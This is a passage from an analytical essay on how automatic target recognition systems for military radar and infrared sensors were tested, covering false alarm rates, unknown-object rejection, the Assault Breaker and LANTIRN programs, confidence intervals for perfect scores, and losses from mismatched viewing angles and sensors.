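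Novak and colleagues measured their false alarm rate on about 30 square kilometres. Using one-metre-resolution images, their complete recognizer found 80 percent of the targets and left three false alarms, which they reported as roughly 0.1 per square kilometre. With so few events, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per square kilometre, or from 80 to nearly 1,200 an hour in the wide search. The measurement used the clutter and target images but left out the Humvee and the M35. In the article's separate test of the same classifier, it identified 110 of 194 Humvee images as one of the targets.

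Lincoln Laboratory reasonably replied that the experiment used only the core of the system. The full version also compared new images with old ones of the same place, excluded terrain that vehicles could not use, and showed every result to an analyst, who could order a second, sharper image. The experiment did not measure how much these steps would have reduced the false alarms.

The board worked out what such a second look would cost. Its reasoning starts with an aircraft that searches α square kilometres an hour and produces φ false alarms per square kilometre. Neighbouring false alarms are then about 1/√φ kilometres apart, and a new one appears every 1/(αφ) hours. A second aircraft that has to fly over each of them must cover that distance in that time, so its speed must be

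v = α√φ

If α is 4,000 and there is one false alarm per square kilometre, the second aircraft would have to fly at 4,000 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of sound. At 0.02 false alarms per square kilometre, it would need to fly at about 570 kilometres an hour, which a jet can do.

One aircraft could do both jobs by interrupting its search to check each alarm. If a check takes T hours, the search rate falls to

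α ÷ (1 + αφT)

With one-minute checks, the search rate falls from 4,000 square kilometres an hour to about 1,700 at the strict setting and about 60 at the sensitive one. These figures are somewhat generous because the board assumed that the second look is always correct.

The 2005 false alarm rates were for images of 0.3-metre resolution, and wide-area radar images are usually coarser. The board judged that false alarm rates at one-metre resolution were up to a hundred times too high for screening the images that one Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft, could collect at its full rate. The Air Force was therefore using only a small fraction of the aircraft's capacity, because analysts could not have kept up with more.

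### When a narrow test is fair

Developers can reply that a narrow test is fair if the use is equally narrow. Nobody expects a cruise missile to tell a tank from a school bus on a motorway if its only job is to check its position. The board's own list of successes supports this reply. Of many attempts over more than thirty years to put ATR into service, it named only a few that had succeeded:

- The Tomahawk cruise missile's scene matcher compares the ground below with a stored picture, and the missile uses the result only to correct its navigation.
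- The air-launched cruise missile does the same with terrain heights, which it measures with a radar altimeter.
- The Longbow Apache attack helicopter has a recognizer in its radar, which took more than ten years to develop before production.
- Some aircraft carry systems that identify other aircraft in the air.

All of them had a narrow focus and limited objectives, and their developers improved them over repeated cycles.

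The cruise missiles show why a narrow task is easier. The missile already has a rough estimate of its position, and the matcher has to find the best fit for one stored scene or height profile, which a passing lorry does not resemble. A test over ground like that on the planned route would fairly measure how well the system does this task.

For weapons and helicopters that look for vehicles, the argument depends on the search area. The board noted that someone has usually narrowed the search so much before a crew or weapon goes after a target that false alarms are unlikely, and the recognizer can run at a sensitive setting. If clutter causes one false alarm per square kilometre, searching a box 500 metres on a side produces, on average, one false alarm in every four searches. In a wide search, the same setting would produce more false alarms than an analyst could handle. The board judged that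 weapons that use ATR only to home in on a target someone has already chosen were entirely feasible with 2005 technology.

Searching a smaller area reduces false alarms from clutter proportionally, but it doesn't change the chance that the system identifies a given confuser, such as a civilian truck, as a target. If the area contains one tank and one target-sized civilian truck, each has a 90 percent chance of triggering an alert at the board's rates. A small search area makes a closed-set test fair only if someone has established by other means that it contains no such trucks.

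The targets that matter can also change after a recognizer is tested. The board observed that high-value targets used to be large military vehicles in forests and fields, but had come to include pickup trucks and individual people in cities. Testing a recognizer on a dozen armoured vehicles did not show that it could identify these newer targets. For near-term use of radar ATR, the board asked for a limited target list, training on non-targets, a reduced detection rate and a human working with the system. The board accepted the developers' argument, but its conditions also rule out much of what made ATR attractive for wide-area surveillance.

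### Learning to reject the unknown

The obvious remedy is to train recognizers on objects that are not targets. In *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection* (2005), Zelnio, Ross and Bryant added models of confusers, objects that can be mistaken for targets, to a recognizer and improved its estimates of how likely each signature was. Zelnio worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory and had advised Dougherty's panel. The hard case was confusers that had not been modeled. At a detection probability of 0.9, the share of these that the recognizer took for targets fell from 50 to 35 percent. With that share held at 10 percent, detection rose from 40 to 65 percent. This is a real improvement, but a recognizer that still accepts a third of unfamiliar confusers would be hard to trust near civilians.

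Many researchers continued to assume a closed list of targets. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing recognizers were built for tests in which the training and test classes match, and so handled unknown classes poorly. They believed theirs was the first work on the problem for ATR. Novak's Humvee and the 2004 confuser tests came earlier, but little of that work seems to have reached researchers who use neural networks.

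Newer experiments usually hold back some of the MSTAR types from training to serve as unknowns. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on seven types and used the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as unknowns. Their method reached 89.0 percent accuracy, compared with 86.8, 86.7 and 73.7 percent for three others. The seven known types make up 1,838 of the 2,425 images in the standard test, or 76 percent. If the experiment used all of these images, and accuracy means the share of correct answers, a network that named the known types with 99 percent accuracy and never rejected an image as unknown would score 75 percent. The weakest of the four methods scored slightly below that, and the best scored 14 points above it, out of a possible 25.

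Unknowns of this kind are hard to detect because they resemble the known types. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found that, of several kinds of unknown object, held-back MSTAR vehicles were the hardest to detect for networks trained with example outliers. More training images of the known types helped with these vehicles but made little difference for the easier unknowns. A developer who tests rejection only on easy outliers can therefore report good results without solving the problem that troubled the board.

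Twenty years after the board's report, Zelnio was still working on the problem. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images and a few real ones, covering ten types of target and three types of confuser. They then tested the networks on real images that included confusers the networks had never seen. The table compares accuracy on the targets alone with accuracy on all the test images, where a confuser counts as correct only if the system rejects it. All the results shown are for networks trained with 250 real images.

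| System | Targets only | Targets and confusers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| Average of 25 networks | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25 networks combined by another small network | 91.8% | 76.3% |

Averaging 25 networks raised the closed-set score by six points but the score with confusers by only three, so the gap between them grew from 15 to 18 points. The averaged system separated targets from unseen confusers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At the chosen threshold, however, it still mistook many confusers for two of the target types. Flynn and colleagues report all of these measures side by side, so readers can see how much the closed-set score leaves out.

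*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since revised to include work from 2026, still lists the ability to handle new target categories among the requirements for an effective recognizer. It describes using such systems in real operations as challenging.

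## Good weather and open ground: Assault Breaker and LANTIRN

A recognizer also needs its target to stand out from the surroundings, which depends partly on the weather. Weather mattered little in the tests described so far, because radar like MSTAR's works through cloud. Many weapons find their targets by infrared or millimetre waves, which weather affects much more.

Two American programs that began around 1980 relied on such sensors to find tanks in central Europe, where fog, rain and woods are common. DARPA's Assault Breaker was meant to scatter small self-guided weapons over Soviet tank columns. The Air Force's LANTIRN (Low-Altitude Navigation and Targeting Infrared for Night) was a pair of pods that would let fighter pilots attack in the dark. Testers fired Assault Breaker in the New Mexico desert, and the Air Force first used LANTIRN in combat in the Persian Gulf.

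### Why a desert makes vehicles easy to find

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and warm objects give off more than cool ones. A tank with a hot engine therefore shows up as a bright patch on cooler ground. Water vapour absorbs some of this contrast on its way to the sensor, and the droplets in fog and cloud absorb and scatter far more. If each kilometre of air removes the same fraction, the contrast left at distance R is

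C(R) = C(0) × e^(−γR)

where γ measures how strongly the air weakens infrared. The table uses round, illustrative values of γ and a tank that looks 10 degrees warmer than the ground.

| Air | γ per km | Contrast at 1 km | Contrast at 5 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 0.1 | 9.0 degrees | 6.1 degrees |
| Humid | 0.5 | 6.1 degrees | 0.8 degrees |
| Fog or cloud | 5 | 0.07 degrees | none |

Humidity makes little difference to a small weapon that starts its search a kilometre above the tank, but it can hide the tank from a pilot five kilometres away. Fog or cloud prevents both from finding the tank.

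A clear sky also increases the temperature contrast between a tank and the ground. On a clear night, dry ground cools quickly while a tank's thick steel stays warm longer. Cloud returns some of the heat to the ground, and rain brings the tank and the ground to nearly the same temperature. Deserts cause problems by day, however. Critics of the Maverick, an infrared-guided anti-tank missile, said rocks heated by the midday sun easily led it off target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Makes Perfect Score*.

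Millimetre waves pass through fog much better than infrared does, but raindrops scatter them because the drops are about as large as the wavelength. An active sensor sends out pulses and detects the echoes. A tank's many metal corners return strong echoes, while smooth dry sand returns little. Leaves, wet grass and buildings return much more, which makes the tank harder to pick out. A passive sensor only receives natural radiation. Metal reflects the sky, which is very cold at these wavelengths when the air is clear and dry, so a tank looks like a cold spot on warm ground. Cloud and rain make the sky look warmer and weaken this contrast.

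An enemy can deliberately make these problems worse. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, listed ways to do this in *Technology Issues* (1987), a chapter of its report on new weapons for NATO. Crews can cover their tanks with nets or fresh branches. They can stop in towns, which produce severe clutter for both kinds of sensor, or in dry snow, which can swamp a vehicle's signature. A convincing infrared decoy needs about one kilowatt, which a small propane bottle can supply for several hours. Soviet tanks were also generally harder to detect than American ones, partly because Soviet designers had reduced the tanks' heat signature.

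Designers can respond with a more sensitive sensor, but it will also produce more false alarms. Combining infrared and millimetre-wave sensors helps, because a disguise that works in one band may fail in the other. The combination also adds cost and may reduce reliability. In 1987 the office could not say whether anyone would find a practical balance.

### Eleven steps to a tank column

DARPA began Assault Breaker in 1978 to attack Warsaw Pact tank divisions with missiles from a distance. If the Pact broke through NATO's front line, fresh divisions were expected to follow from the rear, and NATO's only non-nuclear way to reach them was to send aircraft through heavy air defences.

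An aircraft behind the front would find moving vehicles with a radar called Pave Mover. A ground station would process the radar data, and a commander would choose a target. A missile would fly towards it while the radar corrected its course, then release submunitions, small weapons that find and attack individual tanks. General Dynamics built one that steered itself into a tank. Avco built the Skeet, which used an infrared sensor to find a tank's hot engine compartment and fired a metal slug at it. No person checked the target at this last stage, so each submunition needed a simple form of ATR that could tell a tank from everything else.

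GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) counted eleven steps in the ground-launched version. If each step independently worked 95 percent of the time, the whole chain would work 57 percent of the time, or 31 percent at 90 percent per step. Pentagon officials nevertheless believed that the system could destroy enough vehicles within hours to keep the reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough. The services' preliminary estimate was $5.3 billion for a minimum force, enough to cover the fronts of two American corps. That included about $130 million for DARPA's demonstration, which was to end in mid-1982.

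GAO examined the plans for that demonstration in February 1981, well before the final firings. An Army study of May 1980 had called the test conditions benign and suggested more tests in a realistic environment. A study for the Army's missile command had concluded that DARPA would not test the seekers, the sensors that guide submunitions to their targets, in representative terrain or climate, or against representative countermeasures. The former head of the Pentagon's committee on seekers said this was his main technical concern. DARPA also planned to simulate the command and communications links.

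The engineers had not designed the development radar to distinguish armoured vehicles from less valuable ones, and DARPA did not plan to test whether it could. Pentagon representatives thought the radar might need this ability for Assault Breaker to be worth its cost. A joint Army and Air Force working group had warned in June 1980 that the lack of it could jeopardize the concept. Without it, the radar might direct a missile at a column of supply trucks, where even a submunition that worked perfectly would find no tank to hit.

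The design also assumed that enemy tanks would travel in certain groupings, an assumption the Defense Department had not formally checked with its intelligence agency. The range crew could park tanks in whatever pattern suited the dispenser, but a Soviet commander who knew about the weapon could space his tanks farther apart.

GAO judged that Assault Breaker could add a significant capability but said it was too early to forecast success. It recommended that the Secretary of Defense review the test plans before deciding on full-scale development. The Pentagon was already considering a delay of about two years, which would leave time for more tests.

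### Five tanks, five hits

The developers did test the seekers against difficult backgrounds before the full firings. According to *DARPA Technical Accomplishments Volume II* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991), engineers carried the seekers on helicopters and mounted them on raised platforms above targets. They put much effort into measuring how well the seekers distinguished tanks from the infrared backgrounds expected in battle, and both submunitions passed. Van Atta and colleagues wrote this history for DARPA, and it is largely favourable to the program.

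Missile flights were less consistent. The Office of Technology Assessment reprinted a table listing each of 14 flights with two types of missile. The table was by Steven Canby, an analyst who wrote about the operational limits of such weapons. The counts below for each function leave out flights in which the testers did not try it.

| Function | Flights that tried it | Full successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
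| Radar finds the target | 6 | 4 |
| Submunitions descend properly | 10 | 2 |
| Submunition locks on to a target | 5 | 3 |
| Submunition engages a single target | 5 | 2 |
| Submunitions engage several targets | 3 | 1 |
| Submunitions engage a moving target | 0 | none |

All 14 launches succeeded, but no flight included a successful test of every function. The table shows successful radar searches and successful submunition attacks on different days, but no flight in which a successful search led to a successful attack.

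Several of Assault Breaker's final tests, held at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982, failed. The best result came in the last test, when five General Dynamics submunitions hit five tanks, one each. The tanks were stationary, although the concept was designed for moving tanks, and a ground radar stood in for the airborne one. The Skeets hit nothing in these final tests. Van Atta and colleagues add that the contractors had put substantial amounts of their own money into the tests.

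The Office of Technology Assessment found that successful demonstrations of smart submunitions, in Assault Breaker and for years afterwards, took place in clear weather with little clutter, against targets with enhanced heat signatures. The enhanced signatures in effect raised C(0) in the formula above, and the clear weather kept γ low.

### What a perfect score proves

Five hits in five shots is a 100 percent hit rate, and the usual formula for a confidence interval, given earlier, breaks down here. With no misses it produces an interval of zero width, as if five shots had settled the matter. A better method asks how low the true hit rate could be and still give a perfect score reasonably often. If each shot hits with probability p, the chance of n hits in n shots is pⁿ. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5 percent, with the other 2.5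 percent conventionally reserved for the upper end:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Perfect score | Lower 95% bound on the true hit rate |
| --- | --- |
| 4 of 4 | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 11 of 11 | 72% |

Ten hits in ten shots are therefore compatible with a weapon that misses three times in ten. Showing a true hit rate of at least 90 percent takes about 35 hits in a row. The first row also matches a real test. SpaceWar's *UAV BATs A Few Direct Hits In US Army-Northrop Grumman Tests* (2002) reports that BAT, a later anti-tank submunition, scored four hits in four attempts at White Sands. The targets were moving, which made the test harder than Assault Breaker's last one, but four shots prove little about the hit rate.

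The last row is also a real case. In early 1985 Hughes Aircraft, which made the Maverick, announced 11 direct hits in 11 launches over seven days, by day and night, against targets that included moving tanks. Hughes had earlier reported 20 hits in 26 launches, or 77 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 91 percent. A missile with a true hit rate of 77 percent would hit 11 times in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the new result suggests an improvement but doesn't quite establish one. The calculation also assumes that the 11 launches were a fair sample. Hughes said the Air Force's test program included more launches, but the overall success rate was classified.

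For Assault Breaker, even the 48 percent lower bound is too high, because the formula assumes that the shots were independent. The five submunitions fell in the same test, over the same ground and in the same weather, so a warm patch of sand that registered as a tank could have made several fail together. Counted as one successful attack, the test gives a lower bound of 2.5 percent. More firings at stationary, heated tanks in clear desert air would not reduce the uncertainty about moving tanks in a German forest.

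Live missiles were too expensive to fire by the dozen in each kind of weather. Twenty years later, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001) still described ATR field tests as "limited in scope and duration" and outlined plans to simulate a wider range of conditions.

### A feasibility test and a ten-billion-dollar budget

Defenders of Assault Breaker can reasonably reply to much of this that DARPA set out to build a prototype and show that the parts could work together, and left the design of a real weapon to the services. One success can be enough to show that something is possible. Van Atta and colleagues concede that the last test took place under "somewhat simplified conditions" but think these were probably all that the money and schedule allowed. They believe the test proved the concept and that the services could have started full-scale development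 if they had wanted to.

The reply holds for the narrow claim. Before 1982, a sceptic could doubt that a submunition released from a missile would find and hit a tank by itself, and after the last test that doubt was hard to maintain. But a decision to start full-scale development requires more evidence than this. The original schedule was meant to let the Pentagon decide in late 1981, based on a demonstration that GAO expected to yield only limited data on effectiveness in a real battle. Planners needed data on battlefield effectiveness to choose between Assault Breaker and cheaper, shorter-range weapons.

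The results also encouraged General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, to persist with his plan for attacking Warsaw Pact reinforcements, according to Van Atta and colleagues. They write that Assault Breaker's success affected all discussion, in the United States and abroad, of whether smaller forces could cope with a Warsaw Pact attack. The answer depends on how many tanks the weapons would destroy in combat, which the demonstration had not measured. None of this shows an official quoting five out of five as a combat hit rate, and there were sceptics at the time, including some Europeans who expected such technology to fail in battle.

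Most of the money went to the parts that did not need to recognize targets automatically. Pave Mover became JSTARS, an airborne radar that tracks vehicles for operators on board and on the ground. One of the missiles became ATACMS, an Army missile whose first conventional warheads carried unguided bomblets for use against people and light equipment. The Army postponed the tank-seeking submunition to a later version. Van Atta and colleagues blame this on disputes between the services, technical delays and too little attention to cost, so it does not prove that the seekers failed. By 1991, JSTARS and ATACMS were expected to cost nearly $10 billion together, compared with the about $155 million that DARPA had spent on Assault Breaker and related studies.

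DARPA's *Assault Breaker* page lists JSTARS and ATACMS among several smart-weapon systems that built on the program and were "ultimately fielded with high success." That is a fair claim for the radar and the missile, but it doesn't show whether small weapons could find tanks by themselves in European weather.

### The recognizer that LANTIRN left out

LANTIRN kept a pilot in the loop, but it was originally supposed to do more than help him see. Time's *Questioning another weapon* summarized the pitch as a system that would guide pilots close to the ground at night or in bad weather, spot enemy targets and automatically program missiles to attack them. The price was $1 billion. Martin Marietta began development in September 1980. The navigation pod had a wide infrared view and a terrain-following radar. The targeting pod, which was harder to develop, had a sharper infrared sensor and a laser,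 and was meant to house the automatic recognizer.

GAO's *The Air Force LANTIRN Program Must Surmount Some Formidable Difficulties* (1982) reported that two assumptions behind the Air Force's case for the system no longer seemed valid. Nobody knew whether one pilot could fly as low as the studies assumed without being overworked, and the expected cost had more than tripled. The program had also skipped the early reviews at which officials might have weighed its risks, and the Air Force had just lengthened the schedule by more than a year. GAO recommended that Congress look at new cost-effectiveness studies before providing more money, and end the program or consider alternatives if the results were unfavourable.

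GAO's public summary and recommendations from its 1982 audit mention neither the recognizer nor any test of it. What GAO has published supports only a finding about cost, workload and management, though people sometimes treat the audit as a finding against ATR.

The tests that followed dealt with more basic problems than recognition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming On and Coming Up* (1985), the first targeting pods leaked and their wires broke. After engineers repackaged the pod, it could not attack small targets at the required distances, and the Air Force considered giving up that ability. Changes to the tracking software did not solve the problem, so engineers rebuilt all the optics to let more infrared through. The program director, Colonel James Fain, expected this to almost double the pod's capability.

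Fain told the magazine that "hitting tanks has been oversold in a lot of cases". He explained that the designers had chosen the tank as a standard because a pod that could find one could also find bridges and missile sites. The magazine also reported, more modestly than Time, that LANTIRN would work at night under the weather but "not in the weather", because infrared does not pass through cloud.

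The Air Force also tested parts of LANTIRN in harsher weather than New Mexico's. After more than a year of night flights, some in high humidity, it flew the navigation pod over New Brunswick, Canada, for its European-type climate. *Fighting Around the Clock* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1987) reported that the targeting pod's 1986 operational test included humid and rainy conditions that taxed it "to the utmost". The Air Force then asked for somewhat better performance from the wide infrared view and the automatic tracker, but allowed low-rate production to start. Fain said that the contractor had since corrected the problems. Even so, Chelimsky (1988) told Congress in *Weapons Testing* that GAO had reviewed operational tests of six weapons, including LANTIRN, and found significant shortfalls in every case in how realistically testers had stressed the equipment.

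By January 1987 the targeting pod had the space and electrical fittings for a recognizer, but the recognizer itself was "yet to be incorporated". The U.S. Air Force fact sheet describes a system with automatic tracking, which is much easier than recognition. A tracker starts from a target that the pilot has already pointed at and looks for the same patch in the next picture, a fraction of a second later, when the weather, background and viewing angle have hardly changed. A recognizer has to match the picture against signatures recorded on another day, perhaps in another climate.

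The Air Force's reasons for dropping the recognizer are poorly documented. According to an unsigned history reposted on a defence forum in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to upgrade Pakistan F-16 fighter jets*, the program was halted and reshaped in 1983 to reduce technical risk, above all in the recognizer. This is weak evidence, but it fits the better-documented record. The recognizer would have used the same infrared picture as the pilot, and until the new optics arrived, that picture was not good enough for small targets at the required distance.

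### The Gulf War

F-15 crews used LANTIRN in the desert during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi crews had buried their tanks in sand to hide them, but Lockheed Martin's *A LANTIRN in the Night* explains that sand cools faster than metal after dark, so the tanks stood out in infrared and the F-15 crews bombed them. Lockheed Martin is the successor to the pod's maker, but the physics is right, and the result shows how well the sensor worked in good conditions.

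GAO then compared the results of the whole air campaign with what the Pentagon and manufacturers had claimed for their weapons. In a July 1996 summary of a classified study, it concluded that the data did not show that expensive aircraft were generally more capable than cheaper ones, and did not fully support the claims for guided munitions. Aircraft had used an average of 2.2 guided munitions for each target destroyed, not the one implied by the slogan "one target, one bomb."

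A longer unclassified version followed in 1997 and compared manufacturers' statements with the record. GAO found that crews could use LANTIRN beneath cloud, but that its ability to find targets through cloud, haze, smoke, dust or humid air was limited at best. Fain's office had conceded much of this in 1985.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) soon replied from the Air Force's side. It argued that planners often sent a second bomb as insurance, and that 2.2 bombs per target was excellent compared with 176 in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. It also quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who objected that GAO had averaged all the strikes between two damage assessments. That method would give equal credit to a bomb that destroyed a target and one that merely followed it.

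The point about insurance is sound. If one hit destroys a target, an average of 2.2 bombs per target would mean that each bomb had a 45 percent chance if crews dropped one at a time until they succeeded, and about a 70 percent chance if planners always sent two together. The average alone is not enough to tell which is closer, and Kaminski's objection casts similar doubt on GAO's comparisons between aircraft. Neither reply answers GAO's finding about cloud and haze. The comparison with unguided bombs in earlier wars shows that guidance helps enormously when a crew can see the target, and GAO's finding does not contradict that.

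In the Gulf, planners chose buildings and bridges in advance and crews searched for tanks themselves on infrared screens, so the record does not measure how well a recognizer would have done. It is still relevant to ATR because software that depends on an infrared picture cannot find a tank hidden by cloud. In clear desert air, a recognizer would have received the same sharp picture as the crews but would still have had to decide which warm shapes were tanks.

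## Viewing angles and sensors that matched the training data

LANTIRN's automatic tracker had an easy task because it compared pictures taken from almost the same place, a fraction of a second apart. Testers can make recognition nearly as easy by collecting test images at the same angles and with the same sensor as the training images. A vehicle's signature changes so much with viewing angle that matching the angles alone can raise a score by tens of points.

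### Why one vehicle has many signatures

A radar image of a vehicle consists mainly of bright points where corners and flat surfaces send back a strong echo. Engineers call these points scattering centres. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, set out the usual formula for them, in which each echo depends on the radar's frequency and on the direction from which it looks. For a flat surface of length L, the echo falls from its maximum by the factor

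sin(x) ÷ x, with x = 2πL × sin(Δ) ÷ λ

where λ is the wavelength and Δ is the angle by which the vehicle has turned away from facing the radar squarely. The echo first vanishes when sin(Δ) = λ ÷ 2L. MSTAR's radar had a wavelength of about three centimetres, so the echo from a three-metre hull side disappears after a turn of about 0.3 degrees. The echo from a ten-centimetre bracket lasts for about nine degrees. As a vehicle turns, its long surfaces flash and go dark almost at once, while its small corners change slowly.

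The depression angle changes the image in two other ways. A steeper view shortens the radar shadow behind the vehicle. It also shifts high parts towards the radar, because a radar sorts echoes by distance and a roof is closer to the aircraft than the ground directly below it. On flat ground, for a height h and a depression angle θ,

shadow length = h ÷ tan(θ)
shift of the roof = h × tan(θ)

| Depression angle | Shadow of a vehicle 2 m high | Shift of its roof towards the radar |
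| --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 17° | 6.5 m | 0.6 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

When the radar's depression angle changes from 17 to 15 degrees, the target's roof shifts by about eight centimetres in the image, a quarter of the smallest detail that MSTAR's radar could resolve. A change from 17 to 45 degrees shifts the roof by 1.4 metres and shortens the shadow by more than two thirds.

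A new radar produces a different image even if the vehicle and the angles stay the same. In the formula for scattering centres, an echo varies with frequency f as f^α, where α depends on the reflector's shape. It is 1 for three plates that meet in an inside corner and −1 for the tip of an outside corner. If a new radar works at 15 gigahertz instead of 10, the first echo grows by half and the second shrinks by a third, so the ratio between them more than doubles. Dougherty lists other differences, including noise, focusing errors, image compression and the squint angle, which is how far forward or backward of the aircraft's side the radar looks. The planned use determines some of these, but others will not match the training data.

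### Seventeen degrees against fifteen

The standard MSTAR experiment trains at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tests at 15, so the viewing geometry barely changes. The training set has between 232 and 299 images of each vehicle, covering all headings. If they are evenly spaced, every test image has a training image within about 0.8 degrees of its heading. The test images also show the same individual vehicle, usually on the same grass. A recognizer that only looked up the most similar stored picture could do well on such a test.

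A matched test is still useful for checking that a method works at all, but MSTAR's sponsors intended to go further. Keydel and colleagues described "extended operating conditions" that deliberately differed from the training data. These covered depression and squint angles, turret positions, added equipment, partial concealment and differences between vehicles of one type. Keydel and colleagues wrote that the conditions could have a "profound impact" on signatures, and that the program had designed them to reflect real battlefield scenarios.

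Two years later, Mossing and Ross (1998) tested recognition while changing one such condition at a time, and warned that even these tests did not represent the battlefield. This method lets a tester identify what caused a loss in performance, but it covers few of the possible combinations, as Higdon's count shows.

Later researchers using the public images mostly stayed closer to the training data than Mossing and Ross's warning would suggest. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf tabulate the five most cited tests under extended conditions, and four of them still use test images from 15 degrees. One of these four adds other versions of the same vehicles, and the other three alter the standard test images in software by adding noise, covering part of the picture or lowering the resolution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had measured examples of real concealment, and they point out in *ATRNet-STAR* that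 covering a patch with zeros does not look like it.

The fifth test does change the angle, to 30 and 45 degrees. The public data at those angles cover only three of the ten types: the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the BRDM-2 scout car and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. Random guessing among three types is right a third of the time, and these three differ greatly in shape. Liu and colleagues write that existing algorithms have reached peak performance on MSTAR's popular settings, including changed viewing angles. That is a real achievement, but telling a scout car from a self-propelled gun at 45 degrees does not show that a recognizer could tell a T-62 from a T-72.

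### A missile detector that stayed confident

Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the best-known military example of an angle mismatch in a 2021 news report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recognition program had trained on one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It performed well under perfect conditions, but it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" when testers gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from nearly straight above.

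Simpson was more troubled by the program's confidence, which stayed at about 90 percent. An officer willing to accept one wrong report in ten would have trusted it, even though three in four would have been wrong. The headline can mislead because the 90 percent was the program's own estimate, not a measured success rate. One likely reason for such overconfidence is the forced choice described earlier, which can give a high probability to a picture unlike anything in the training set.

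The account rests on the remarks of one official, who did not name the program. The report does not give the number of images, the score under the original conditions or the meaning of "right", which could refer to missiles found or to detections that were correct. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss came from the angle. An oblique picture shows the long side of a missile and its launcher, while a vertical one shows only their tops, so the angle is a plausible main cause.

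Simpson blamed the training data and said that the result was no reason to stop pursuing AI for detecting targets. Both points are reasonable, but adding vertical pictures to the training set would fix the program only for vertical views. Its confidence figure would be no more reliable for other unfamiliar inputs.

### When the production sensor replaced the development sensor

A sensor can also change during a program without anyone intending to test the recognizer under new conditions. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board reported in 2005 that one program had updated its sensor between development and production. The recognizer then did worse because its signature library, which had been very expensive to collect, came from the old sensor. The board did not name the program or give the size of the loss, so the case shows only that such a change can make recognition worse in practice.

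In an early demonstration, a developer can report an accurate score for a sensor that the armed forces will never use. The board connected the problem to budgets, because programs did not always fund the updating and upkeep of their signature libraries. Money for automatic target recognition usually came with a particular sensor or aircraft, and long "dry spells" followed. The board wanted the collection of target and background images to continue between programs to keep pace with new sensors and new kinds of targets.

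### Forty vehicles and four angles

The ATRNet-STAR dataset makes it easier to see which differences between training and test data reduce accuracy most. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, commissioned a company to image 40 types of civilian vehicle with radar carried by a drone. The images cover two radar bands, X and Ku, and depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The work took nearly two years.

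The set contains 194,324 images, and Liu and colleagues describe it as ten times the size of MSTAR. That total counts most views more than once. It includes 97,375 images in ground coordinates and 96,949 in the radar's own coordinates, which are two versions of nearly the same views. The radar also recorded each view in four polarizations, which are combinations of the directions in which the sent and received waves vibrate. Counting all versions of a view as one leaves about 24,000 views, or about 600 for each type. MSTAR has 14,557 images in a single polarization.

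Liu and colleagues trained ten recognizers on part of the data and tested them on the rest, changing one condition in each experiment. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

| What differed between training and test | Best of ten recognizers | Worst of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Radar band: X to Ku | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Polarization: one to the other three | 84.6% | 49.0% |
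| Depression angle: 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 39.2% |
| Depression angle: 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 19.2% |
| Depression angle: 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 8.1% |
| Heading: 0–60° to 60–360° | 29.0% | 14.9% |
| Scene: two simple to three cluttered | 33.6% | 12.9% |

ConvNeXt, a modern network designed for ordinary photographs, performed best at new depression angles. It scored 96.0 percent on the random split, but lost 33 points when the angle rose from 15 to 30 degrees and another 42 at 60 degrees. These losses are much larger than one would expect from the MSTAR tests. The larger number of target types, the closer resemblance among civilian cars and the cluttered scenes probably all contribute, since each makes it harder to recognize a target by its rough outline when the details change.

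Changing the angle hurt recognition more than changing the polarization, and the size of the training set doesn't explain the difference, since both experiments used 24,361 training images and 73,014 test images. The polarization experiment was easier because the radar recorded all four polarizations of each view, so the network had already trained on the same vehicle, ground and angle that it met in the test. The change of band may have been easier for the same reason, because the drone carried antennas for both bands. These two rows therefore don't show that a network would work nearly as well with a different radar. A new radar may also have a different resolution, noise level and image processing, and Liu and colleagues have not yet studied the effect of resolution.

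In the heading experiment, Liu and colleagues split the unfamiliar headings into five sectors of 60 degrees. All ten recognizers did best on the sector from 300 to 360 degrees, where the top score was 46.7 percent. The sector from 60 to 120 degrees also borders the training headings, but the top score there was 34.4 percent. The likely reason for the difference is that vehicles look much the same on both sides, so a view from 330 degrees is roughly the mirror image of one from 30 degrees, which was among the training headings. The recognizers apparently did much worse on headings where this symmetry didn't help.

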